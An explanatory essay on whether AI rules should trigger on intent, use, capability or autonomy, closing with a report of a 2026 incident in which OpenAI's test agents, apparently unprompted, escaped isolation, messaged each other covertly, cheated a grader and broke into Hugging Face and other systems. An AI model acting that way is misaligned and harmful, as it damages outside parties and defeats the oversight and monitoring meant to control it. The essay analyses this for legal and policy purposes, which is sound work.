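# Intent-based and capability-based triggers for regulating AI agents

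## What makes a rule on AI apply: use, intent, capability and autonomy

The trigger of a legal rule is the fact that makes the rule apply. A speeding penalty applies once a car exceeds the limit, and a burglary law applies to someone who enters a building meaning to steal. Lawmakers disagree about which triggers to choose for rules on artificial intelligence (AI). Some want a rule to apply when a person misuses an AI system or means harm by it. Others want it to apply when a system can do something dangerous, whatever its user wants, or when it acts with little human direction. AI agents are systems that pursue a task over many steps and act through tools such as a web browser or a code terminal. They have made the choice harder because they can do damage that nobody asked for.

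### The parts of a rule

A rule on AI has four parts, which a drafter can set separately: the trigger, which makes the rule apply; the party bound, which is the person or company that must comply when it applies; the duty, which is what that party must do or avoid; and the moment the rule takes effect. Some rules, such as compulsory testing, take effect before any harm, and others, such as liability for damages, only afterwards. Motoring law includes both, requiring a licence before someone first drives and allowing a charge of dangerous driving afterwards.

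The trigger in California's SB 1047, an AI bill that the state's governor vetoed in 2024, was chiefly the amount of computation used to train a model, according to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025). The bill would have required the model's developer to submit a safety plan and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or very costly damage. It would therefore have worked partly before harm and partly after it, when the state's attorney general could have sued.

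Distinguishing a trigger from the duty attached to it prevents a common confusion, since someone who objects to the trigger may really object to the weight of the duty. The same fact could trigger a duty to publish a safety plan or a duty to wait for a licence, which is a much heavier burden. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour entity-based regulation, in which rules apply to a company because of its size or activity. Their sample wording covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on developing broadly capable AI. But they also allow for a mixed design, in which a property of one model triggers duties that cover the whole company, including how it guards its secrets and vets its staff.

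Any trigger stands in for a reason to regulate. Legal philosopher Frederick Schauer's *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991) describes a rule as a generalization backed by a justification. A minimum driving age of sixteen, for example, rests on the idea that only responsible people should drive. The rule is overinclusive because it covers people who do not pose the danger it targets, such as fifteen-year-olds who would drive well. It is also underinclusive because it misses people who do, such as the many adults who drive badly. A restaurant's "No dogs allowed" sign has both faults, since it excludes a well-behaved guide dog but does not exclude a bear.

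Lawmakers could avoid the misfit by stating only the aim. Schauer compares a police officer who may ticket anyone driving above fifty-five miles an hour with one told simply to "ensure safe driving". The second instruction fits each case better, but it leaves the officer to decide what the law is. A rule limits officials only if they follow it even where it fits badly. Misfiring in some cases is therefore a weak objection to a trigger, and it is more useful to compare its errors with those of other triggers. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) take the same practical view of numerical thresholds in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, calling them "often imperfect but necessary tools".

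### Three meanings of "intent-based"

An intent-based trigger depends on a person's state of mind or on how that person uses a system. The label combines three facts that don't always match: a guilty state of mind, the actual use, and the purpose the maker declares for its product. Suppose a company sells a chatbot for answering customers' questions, and a shop manager uses it in good faith to rank job applicants. The declared purpose is customer service and the actual use is hiring, but nobody has a guilty state of mind.

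A use-based rule attaches to an application of AI, such as hiring or hacking, whatever model performs it. A rule on hiring would cover the shop manager, and a use-based rule need not require any wrongdoing. The British government adopted this approach in a 2022 policy paper, which proposed to "regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself" (quoted in Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025). How much such a rule covers depends on how its drafters describe the use, so use-based rules can be overinclusive too. HB 1709, a Texas bill of 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments wherever an AI system made decisions with a "material impact" on people's access to jobs, banking and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that because the bill counted small choices along the way as decisions, a business that only advertised a job on social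 media might have had to write an assessment.

Article 3 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, defines "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales and promotional material, and technical documentation. An inspector can check those documents without guessing what anyone was thinking. The weakness is that the provider writes them. The Act partly makes up for this by also defining "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which covers uses outside the declared purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems.

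General-purpose models make it even harder to regulate by declared intent, because they can perform many kinds of task, including ones their developer did not plan for. A seller can truthfully describe such a model as an assistant for almost anything, which tells a regulator very little.

### From purpose to strict liability

The mental element of an offence is the state of mind that the law requires for guilt. It matters which one a statute names, because a case that fails under one mental element may succeed under another. The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code*, which many US states have drawn on, has four grades of mental element.

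A man acts purposely if breaking the greenhouse glass is his conscious object, as when he throws a brick at it. He acts knowingly if he wants something else but is aware that the glass is practically certain to break, as when he fells a tree across the greenhouse for firewood. He acts recklessly if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, as when he practises golf shots towards the glass, aware that a ball may go through. He acts negligently if he should have seen such a risk but did not, as when he leaves a trampoline untied through a day of storm warnings without thinking of the danger. For both recklessness and negligence, the Code requires a gross departure from proper conduct, so an ordinary lapse is not enough.

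Strict liability ranks below these grades and requires no mental element. If the man's goat gets through a sound fence and into the greenhouse, he must pay under a law that makes owners liable for straying animals, however careful they were. In criminal law, the Code calls this "absolute liability" and allows it mainly for minor violations and for offenses in other statutes where the legislature plainly intended it.

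Proof of a higher mental state satisfies a requirement for a lower one. Where a statute names no mental state, the Code requires at least recklessness. It treats "with intent" as meaning purpose, the hardest mental state to prove. It ordinarily applies the required mental state to every material part of an offence, including the conduct, the surrounding circumstances and the result. A person who means to obtain a file may therefore still lack the required mental state about not having permission.

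Purpose, knowledge and recklessness depend on what a person actually thought, while negligence measures the person against an outside standard. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, explain that the main reason for requiring proof of actual thought is to protect human liberty. If people risked punishment for honest mistakes, they would hold back from innocent and even valuable acts, which is why the US Supreme Court required prosecutors of online threats to show that the speaker understood the fear he was causing. Ayres and Balkin see no such liberty to protect in a computer program. They warn that if liability depends on intention, nobody may be liable for harm done through AI, and they would hold the people who design and use the programs to outside standards such as reasonable care. Their reasoning is strong for the software but weaker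 for an individual user facing prison, whose own liberty is still at stake.

### Capability, autonomy and agents

A capability trigger depends on what a system can do. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) distinguishes a system's applications ("what it is used for") from its capabilities ("what it can do"), and gives the example of two virtual assistants, one that reminds its owner of friends' birthdays and one that can buy things. The main attraction of capability triggers is that they can take effect before a capability is used and causes harm. A lawmaker worried about unwanted purchases could regulate the second assistant before it had bought anything.

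Regulators can test a capability directly, for example by checking whether a model can find and exploit a software flaw, or they can use a proxy such as a compute threshold, a limit on the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. They can also define a capability relative to other models, as the EU AI Act does. Its "high-impact capabilities" are those that match or exceed what the most advanced general-purpose models have shown, so the threshold rises as the technology improves. Models among the most capable of their time are called frontier models, though each law defines the boundary differently.

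Schuett finds that capability triggers tend to be overinclusive, since an industrial robot and a vending machine can both move physical objects but only the robot poses much danger. He rates them well for precision because a system often either has an ability or lacks it. This is true of moving objects but less true of breaking into a well-defended network, an ability that comes in degrees and depends on the tools and computing time available to the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider the dangerous properties of frontier models too "murky and contested" for a statute to name directly, at least for now.

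An autonomy trigger depends on how far a system acts without human direction or approval. Schuett lists automated decision-making among the capabilities, but there is good reason to treat autonomy separately. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes autonomy (how independently of its user an agent acts) from capability (how well it performs on tests), and reports the argument that a designer can set one without the other. For example, a designer can choose whether a product needs its user's approval for every payment without changing the underlying model.

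*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ranks autonomy in five levels by the role left to the user. At level two, the user is a collaborator who plans alongside the agent and can take over at any point. At level four, the user is an approver whom the agent consults only when it fails, reaches a risky state or needs permission. At level five, the user is an observer who can read activity logs and use an emergency off switch. A legislature could attach duties to any of these levels. The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system mentions "varying levels of autonomy" but does not set a level at which heavier duties begin, and according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), the Act contains no legal definition of "agent".

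Intent-based triggers are particularly hard to apply to agents. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes goal autonomy, which stays with the human user, from solution autonomy, which the agent has. The user sets the goal. The agent chooses the means and revises them as it learns more, recruits other AI systems, and acts directly on outside systems, for example by making payments. The user's intent most naturally concerns the goal, but the harm may come entirely from the means.

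Several parties are involved in an agent's action. The developer trains the model, the deployer puts it into service, often after adapting it, and the user gives it a task. Reed and colleagues add the recipient, who is affected by the action but had no part in it. In the EU AI Act, "provider" roughly means the developer, and "deployer" means the person or organisation called the user here. Reed and colleagues observe that no party has all the relevant information, because developers know their model's weaknesses but not its eventual uses, while users know their own plans but not the weaknesses.

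### Four test cases

Four cases show how the triggers diverge.

- Case 1: A fraudster tells an agent to break into a clinic's patient records.
- Case 2: A researcher asks an agent for some publicly available figures, and the agent breaks into a website to get them.
- Case 3: A developer is testing an agent internally, and the agent enters an outsider's computer systems.
- Case 4: An accountant uses the same model for spreadsheets.

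Case 3 resembles a real incident from July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) presents it as evidence that agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

The table assumes that the same model runs in all four cases, that its maker sells or plans to sell it as a general assistant, and that it is good enough at hacking to meet the capability trigger.

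| Trigger | Case 1: fraudster | Case 2: researcher | Case 3: internal test | Case 4: accountant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person intended or knew of the break-in | Yes | No | No | No |
| A person was reckless or negligent about it | Yes | Depends on the warning signs | Depends on the precautions | No |
| Use: AI used to break into computers | Yes | Disputable | Disputable | No |
| Declared purpose: sold for hacking | No | No | No | No |
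| Capability: able to hack | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the rule covers unreleased models | Yes |
| Autonomy: acts without approval of each step | Yes, if left to run | Yes, if left to run | Yes, if left to run | Only if left to run |

Older law handles Case 1 easily, because a person wanted the crime and used the agent to commit it. In Case 2, whether a use-based rule applies depends on whose conduct the drafters had in mind. The researcher used the agent for research, and the agent broke into a website while doing it. A statute that penalises anyone who "uses AI to gain unauthorised access" could be read to cover this case or to exclude it.

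Case 3 concerns when a rule takes effect. The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A capability trigger built on that definition could fail to cover an unreleased model, however dangerous it is.

Strict liability for break-ins would fit the cases better than any row in the table, because it would cover Cases 1, 2 and 3 but not Case 4. But it would apply only after the records had been opened, and someone would still have to decide whether the developer, the deployer or the user should pay.

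The capability trigger applies in Case 4 although nothing has gone wrong. In *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*, published in The Regulatory Review, Kevin Frazier argues that new rules should concentrate on abilities that make previously impractical attacks possible, and leave "boring AI", such as productivity tools, to existing law. But the same general-purpose model can be both a productivity tool and capable of such attacks. How much this overlap matters depends on whom the rule binds. If the rule requires the developer to test the model before release, the accountant has no obligations and may never hear of it. If it binds everyone who runs such a model, she needs permission to use it even for adding up figures.

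## The case for regulating uses and not models

Many opponents of capability triggers want the law to regulate the use of AI rather than the development of models. Matt Perault of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, argued for this in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025). IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, published an essay titled *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use* in February 2026.

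The White House adopted much of this position in March 2026, in a framework for Congress. The framework recommended that states not regulate AI development, penalise developers for crimes that other people commit with their models, or burden the use of AI for anything a person could lawfully do without it (Consumer Finance Monitor, *The White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). States could still enforce their general laws, such as those against fraud. The framework is not binding (WilmerHale, *White House Releases National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and by September Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

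The argument has five premises:

1. AI does harm when somebody uses it, so the danger lies in the use.
2. The maker of a general-purpose model cannot foresee its uses.
3. Existing law already forbids the harmful ones.
4. The authorities can identify wrongdoers and deter them.
5. Rules on models burden research, open release and protected speech.

Supporters of regulating uses do not all rely on the same premises. Perault relies heavily on the third and fourth premises, because he wants prosecutors to enforce existing law after someone breaks it. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and teacher, also wants safety rules for particular products, such as medical devices and self-driving cars, which can apply before any harm occurs.

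### Where the danger lies

In *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024), Ng compares a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor, he argues, so regulators should inspect applications, meaning technologies put to a specific purpose. His *Written Statement of Andrew Ng* to a US Senate forum uses the same comparison to oppose rules based on a model's size, since a 2-horsepower motor and a 100-horsepower motor can both run machinery in a laboratory that makes bioweapons. But Ng also accepted that people can build more dangerous things with large motors than with small ones. If the same is true of models, their power is at least some evidence of risk.

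Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, give a more precise reason in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). A phishing email may say only that a deadline is near and that the details are in an attachment. The email itself is harmless. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model has no access to. A developer could stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences belong outside the model, for example in email scanners and website blocklists.

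Their claim is mainly about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to accidents. They also make an exception for material that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. People who repeat the claim often leave out these limits. Cullen O'Keefe, a legal scholar, replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some safety measures work best on the model and others on the system around it, so a blanket rule against either is unhelpful. Safety engineers use a similar division. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts "downstream" safety, which engineers assess in a particular setting such as a road, with "upstream" safety, which covers matters beyond any one application, such as a model's ability to evade human control.

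Agents also weaken the phishing example, which depends on the model being given only one innocent piece of the crime. An agent that chooses the victim, writes the email, builds the attachment and collects the passwords has most of the context. A careful criminal can still divide the work between separate sessions, so the example partly holds. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves wanted outside testers to watch for when AI could automate the whole sequence, so that defenders would have early warning. That is a reason to measure capabilities, though not necessarily to attach legal duties to them.

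### What a maker can foresee

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2024), says that the creator of a model, like the developer of a web browser or a calculator, cannot ensure that nobody uses it to do harm. If the law made such creators liable for that harm, he argues, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could make general-purpose tools. Fortune (2026) published a related argument that nobody certifying an agent today can predict what it will do with a tool that does not exist yet, so agents should be evaluated continuously in the real world.

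People who write rules for each use can't foresee every use either. Jérémie Harris, an AI security specialist, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that nobody could count all the applications of a system like ChatGPT, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He said that regulating the more extreme risks of such a model one use at a time would be a "losing game of whac-a-mole". The Center for AI Policy's *Broadening AI Regulation Beyond Use Case* (2024) argues that sector-by-sector rules made sense when almost every AI system did one narrow job, because regulators could find the riskiest jobs and set higher standards for them. But a general-purpose model can help with misuse in many sectors at once, and no single sector's regulator is in charge of it.

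Defenders of the premise can answer that a general prohibition needs no list, just as the law of theft does not list every tool a thief might use. This is a good answer for crimes, but it does not help a regulator who must decide in advance which products to inspect.

The premise also supports the case less than its supporters need, because a developer that cannot foresee every use can still foresee some. It may never guess that a customer will use its model to forge a will, but it can test whether the model can break into a network. Ng objected to SB 1047 because no AI builder could ensure that nobody would use its model to cause, for example, $500 million in damage. That is a strong objection to a duty to guarantee safety, but a much weaker one to a duty to take reasonable care, which a developer can meet even if somebody later does harm.

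### Existing law and the reach of new rules

Perault argues that fraud, civil rights, antitrust and consumer protection laws apply whatever tool the offender uses, including AI. He thinks the authorities lack capacity, so prosecutors need technical training and agencies need to share information. He also points out that Congress did not regulate the protocols that carry web pages and email, but could still hold people who misused them to account. This history is selective, because governments do regulate how companies make aircraft, cars and medicines, often before anyone may sell them. The comparison therefore depends on whether a frontier model is more like an internet protocol or one of these products.

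Policy writer Dean Ball distinguished three kinds of rule in *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* (2024), a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He later argued for regulating AI companies as entities. The examples in the table are simplified.

| Kind of rule | Example | Who must act before any harm |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Developers must have the most powerful models approved | A few developers |
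| Use | Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions | Every organisation in the listed fields |
| Conduct | Nobody may break into a computer, with AI or without it | Nobody, beyond obeying the law |

The second example is the EU AI Act's ban on emotion recognition in schools and workplaces, which has exceptions for medical and safety purposes. On the day Ball wrote, OpenAI showed its GPT-4o model guessing a researcher's mood through a phone camera. Ball asked whether ChatGPT had just become unlawful in those settings. It is legal for a person to read someone's mood from their face, so he saw no obvious reason to forbid ChatGPT from doing the same. He preferred to enforce general laws on conduct and to amend them where AI makes new crimes possible.

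His test doesn't account for scale. It is ordinary for a manager to notice that a clerk looks unhappy, but no manager could score every clerk's face all day, as software can. A legislature might reasonably forbid that scoring even though each single glance is lawful. The White House framework has the same weakness, because it would protect any use of AI that would be lawful if done without AI.

Ball was answering Samuel Hammond, who had criticized use-based rules in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Ninety-five theses on AI* (2024). Hammond argued that rules on "use" or "risk" often reach far more people than rules on the technology, even though they sound friendlier to business. A compute threshold applies to a handful of laboratories, while a rule on AI in hiring or lending applies to every firm that hires or lends. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI whom Ball quotes, argued that regulating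 use requires officials to check what everyone is doing, while a laboratory can comply with a rule on the technology and leave its customers free.

Ball replied that the two men had confused rules on uses with rules on conduct. A comment beneath his post, apparently by Hammond, accepted that conduct rules were better than the European approach but maintained that they were still broader than a threshold for frontier laboratories. This objection is strong against use-based rules that impose paperwork but weak against simple prohibitions. A law against computer break-ins applies to everyone, but people who obey it have no forms to fill in. The Texas bill HB 1709 would have covered fewer people but required all of them to complete an impact assessment for each use.

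### Catching and deterring the wrongdoer

Case 1 shows a use-based rule working. A fraudster tells an agent to break into a clinic's patient records. US federal law makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. This law applies to the break-in whichever model performed it, although Ball would class it as a rule on conduct rather than use.

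To convict the fraudster, a prosecutor has to show that he meant to get in and had no permission. The clinic can testify that it never gave him permission, and his instruction to the agent is good evidence of his intent. The company hosting the agent may have a record of that instruction, and investigators can trace the insurers' payments to his bank account. The false bills support a separate charge, since fraud committed with AI is still a crime. *Silicon Valley's Most Prestigious VC Pitches AI Regulatory Ideas to Congress*, from The Daily Upside, covers the proposals in which a16z made this point. Nobody in court needs to know how much computation went into the model or how well it does on hacking tests. Neither the developer nor the accountant in Case 4 has any new duty.

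Narayanan and Kapoor explain why detecting misuse afterward can be easier than having the model prevent it. The model must judge one request at a time, but an investigator can look at hundreds of requests from the same account and may already have a completed attack as evidence of intent. Fear of losing an account or going to prison may also deter others. Narayanan and Kapoor admitted in 2024 that nobody had reliable evidence of how well such monitoring worked, because developers disclosed so little about it.

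Everything in the example depends on finding the fraudster. He can run an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the numbers that make it work, on his own computer, so no hosting company will have a record. Even if he uses a hosted model, the hosting company may not know who he is. *Qwen3.7 Max Challenges Google for Third Place* (2026), an issue of Ng's newsletter The Batch, describes a market in which brokers create fake credentials and intermediaries relay requests through accounts that look legitimate but aren't. In February 2026 Anthropic reported 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it linked to three Chinese AI laboratories.

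Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) suggests, as a partial remedy, that providers could check the identity of customers who want access to the most sensitive capabilities, much as banks do. That would make deterrence more credible without affecting ordinary users. But the duty would fall on providers and depend on what a model can do, so it would be a capability trigger supporting a use-based system.

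### Harm that no penalty can undo

Punishment comes after the harm, and deterrence weakens as the harm grows. If the authorities catch one offender in ten, the fine must be ten times the harm for offenders to pay, on average, for the harm they do. For a break-in that costs a clinic $50,000, the fine would be $500,000, and the threat of prison can make up for what the offender cannot pay. For an attack that does $500 million of damage, the fine would be $5 billion. Hardly any individual could pay that, and prison terms cannot keep growing in proportion. An attacker who expects to die, or whose government protects him, may ignore the threat of punishment.

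Supporters of use-based rules can reply that regulators can prevent harm without starting with the model. Ng would regulate biological products and weapons directly. He argues, as do Narayanan and Kapoor, that written advice is a small part of making a bioweapon, since the attacker must still do difficult laboratory work and spread the result. Regulators can control some of those physical steps. They have far fewer to control in a computer attack, because the agent can find a weakness, write the code and enter the system from the same machine.

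Ng also doubts that the worst outcomes are likely. In his Senate statement he estimated the risk that AI wipes out humanity within a century, using figures he offered only as an illustration. He put the chance that a leading system adopts that goal below 1 in 1,000, the chance that other AI systems fail to stop it below 1 in 100, and the chance that it gains the means below 1 in 100. Multiplied together, these give a risk below 1 in 10 million, and Ng does consider the real risk vanishingly small. The method is reasonable, but errors in the guesses multiply. If each guess is ten times too low, the result is a thousand times higher, at 1 in 10,000.

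His position on computer security has shifted somewhat. In his 2026 letter in The Batch, he wrote that Anthropic's Mythos model was a major advance in finding software flaws and that there was a "legitimate risk" that attackers would exploit those flaws before defenders could fix them. He accepted a White House order under which laboratories voluntarily share frontier models with the government, but warned that having no regulation is often better than having too much. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* also addresses such dangers. Its first pillar is to punish harmful uses, and its third is to protect against catastrophic cyber and national security risks.

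Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments will need years to build the capacity to oversee very powerful AI, so they cannot wait until it exists to start. This supports gathering information and hiring experts early more than it supports restricting models early, because early restrictions might target the wrong danger.

### Research, open release and speech

Perault objects that compliance is costly, and that a large company can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to it while a start-up cannot, so rules on models would protect the biggest firms from competition. Hammond answers that a duty to test and disclose is a small expense for anyone who can afford a training run of more than $100 million. His answer holds only if the threshold excludes small developers and the duty stays light. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the frontier laws in California,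 New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. These duties are lighter than a licensing requirement.

Limits on AI research are hard to define. Some campaigners want to pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that produces their successors. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks whether the pause would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and selects the best results. If the answer is unclear, cautious researchers may avoid harmless work. Lorica prefers to apply existing laws sector by sector, though he finds it more practical to require laboratories to evaluate internal models before using them to build new ones.

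Open release is the hardest case for rules on models. Ng observes that there is no known way to stop someone from retraining an open model to remove its safeguards. Computing and Society's *How should AI be regulated?* summarises the journalist Timothy Lee's argument that Meta would stop publishing models if it were liable for what strangers did with an altered copy. Researchers and small firms would then lose tools they can inspect and adapt. Large firms also care about open release. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Nvidia and others urged US policymakers in July 2026 not to ban open-source models. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft among the companies behind an open letter on the subject.

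But the fact that Ng relies on also supports his opponents. If nobody can keep a model's safeguards in place or recall it once people have copied it, the last chance to prevent misuse comes before release. Hammond expected frontier models to become dangerous to release openly within two years, and noted that "releasing an exotic animal into the wild is a felony". But he also saw immense benefits in open models and thought it pointless to restrict abilities that are already widely available.

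A common argument that restrictions achieve little depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish equally powerful models, which they may not do. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* cites a Reuters report that China was considering limits on advanced models that could include fewer open-weight releases.

In the United States, requiring permission before publishing a model also raises a free-speech question. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged export rules that required him to get a licence before publishing encryption code. A federal appeals panel agreed in 1999 that the rules restrained protected speech, but the court withdrew that decision for a rehearing and the government then relaxed the rules. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. It is uncertain whether that protection extends to model weights,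 because people don't read weights to exchange ideas as programmers do with code.

Use-based rules can also conflict with the First Amendment. The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* reports that federal judges have blocked election deepfake laws in California and Hawaii because of their effect on speech. The speech argument therefore counts against restrictions on publishing either a model or what somebody makes with it, so it does not favour use-based rules in general.

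### When nobody chose the harm

Perault's hammer and Ng's motor do nothing until a person uses them. Leicht argues in *AI Is Not A Product* that people can at present assign blame for AI as they would for a product. The user is at fault for misusing it, and the developer is at fault if it does harm when used as advertised. This becomes difficult when an agent works for many users at once, follows vague instructions or escapes control. It is harder to attribute an agent's actions to someone else the more independently it acts.

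Leicht adds that product rules don't cover a model its developer uses only internally, because the developer has not put a product on the market. The rules may also fail to restrain a company that feels forced by a commercial or geopolitical race to release an unsafe model, since it may break them and accept the penalty. He argues that holding developers strictly liable could stop companies from deploying agents at all, because nobody can predict an agent's actions in detail. He would instead regulate the inputs to AI, such as computing power and the companies that build models, and he accepts that this would not prevent some scams and other harms.

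Supporters of regulating uses can reply that starting an agent and leaving it unsupervised is itself a use, and the law could require care from whoever does it. This would cover the researcher in Case 2 if there were warning signs that the agent might break into a website. It might also cover a developer's internal tests. But such a rule would no longer depend on whether someone intended the harm. It would have to specify how much supervision a given agent needs, which depends partly on what the agent can do and how far it acts alone. Prosecuting someone for a break-in that nobody intended would be even harder.

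Perault's model of enforcement is simple because it starts from "a person uses a computer to commit a crime". The fraudster in Case 1 fits that description, but the researcher in Case 2 asked for public figures, and the developer in Case 3 was running a test. The argument assumes that the person behind a harm chose it, and agents make this the hardest of its assumptions to defend.

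## Hacks no human ordered and the limits of computer crime law

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody at OpenAI had told them to. Senators and lawyers have since used the incident to ask whether hacking law, which deals well with the fraudster in Case 1, can also deal with an agent that breaks in on its own.

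### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a security flaw, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI (2026) explained in its first notice, on 21 July, that it wanted to estimate the models' maximum ability, so it switched off filters that normally stop them from attempting risky cyber activity. It intended the agents to work separately, without open access to the internet. The model behind most of the trouble was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release.

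Many of the tasks may have been impossible. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever correctly answered any of 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up. They found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet, then began looking for solutions on other companies' systems. According to OpenAI's longer account, published in August, most of them already had the right answer by cheating but believed the grader would also check their method. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check it, so breaking into Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

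The agents entered several organisations' systems. On 9 July one of them took control of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing platform. Over the next three days agents used other people's credentials to get into Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of its servers and took full control of one. They obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. Agents running on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. They also used four accounts on four other services, but only read data on two of them. By 19 July agents had administrator control of a research cluster belonging to OpenAI itself.

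The known damage was small compared with the access the intruder gained. According to Virtualization Review (2026), the intruder reached a limited set of Hugging Face's internal datasets and several credentials, but the company reported no sign of changes to its public models or datasets. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. Hugging Face still had to investigate, and it reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

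Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team fixed what it had found and let the tests resume, but the people leading that response did not know the agents had been communicating. OpenAI had a monitoring system that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. The company later concluded that the system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

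Other incidents soon came to light. Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, dates a breach of an Australian government health website by OpenAI's agents to around September. At a Senate hearing that month, Senator Josh Hawley listed attacks on the US Commerce and Education departments, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the websites of companies and universities, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. Nextgov, a news site about government technology, reported that OpenAI's agents had accessed Census and SEC data but had only tried to hack the Education Department's website.

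### Applying the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, the main US law against hacking, makes it a federal offence to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. This offence covers the fraudster, and it also applies to people who go beyond the access they have.

Under the Justice Department's manual, the word "intentionally" means federal prosecutors must be ready to show that the accused knew, while acting, which facts made the access unauthorised (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). The manual is department policy and not part of the Act, but it guides the lawyers who decide whether to bring a charge.

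| What the prosecutor must prove | Case 1: fraudster | Case 2: researcher | Case 3: internal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The defendant accessed a computer | Yes, through the agent | Arguable | Arguable |
| The owner had not authorised the access | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The defendant meant to get in and knew the facts that made it unauthorised | Yes | No | No |

A person who uses software to break into a computer can still be convicted of accessing it illegally. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer and disabled many of them, and a court convicted him under the CFAA. Federal law also punishes a person who wilfully causes someone else to do what would be a crime if that person did it directly. The fraudster in Case 1 therefore cannot escape liability by using an agent. It is less clear that the researcher in Case 2 "accessed"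 the website, or that OpenAI "accessed" Hugging Face, since each only started a process that later went there.

Only a computer's owner, or someone acting for the owner, can authorise access to it. OpenAI could let its agents attack software inside its own test environment, but it could not authorise them to enter Hugging Face's systems. If the figures in Case 2 had been on a page that anyone could open without a password, unauthorised access would be harder to prove and might not have occurred at all.

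The charge fails on awareness in Cases 2 and 3, because the researcher asked for public figures and expected the agent to read public pages. If the researcher watched the agent try one password after another and let it continue, a prosecutor could argue that the researcher was aware from that moment. Finding out the next morning would not be enough, because the researcher has to be aware at the time of the conduct.

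Case 3 is closer, because OpenAI did tell its agents to hack. But it meant them to attack the test software, which it had every right to do. Its staff first connected the activity with Hugging Face on 20 July, more than a week after the agents had got in. Some agents had recorded that the access was probably unauthorised, but the prosecutor must show that a person or company was aware of it. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate hearing that the incident reports would read like a confession if an employee had done the same things.

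Morris argued on appeal that he had never meant to do damage. The court upheld his conviction in 1991 because the CFAA, as it then stood, required him to intend the access but not the damage, and he had meant his program to enter computers he had no right to use. Today's Act also has an offence of recklessly causing damage, but it too applies only after an intentional, unauthorised access. Carelessness about whether an agent will break in is therefore not enough for a conviction, however serious the damage. A victim who sues under the Act has the same difficulty, because the right to sue depends on somebody having violated it.

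Leonard Bailey, former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge" under the current statute. His opinion carries weight because he knows how the department chooses its cases. Security researcher Marcus Hutchins made the same point more simply in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, saying that the crime is knowingly hacking a website.

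### Whether repeated incidents amount to knowledge

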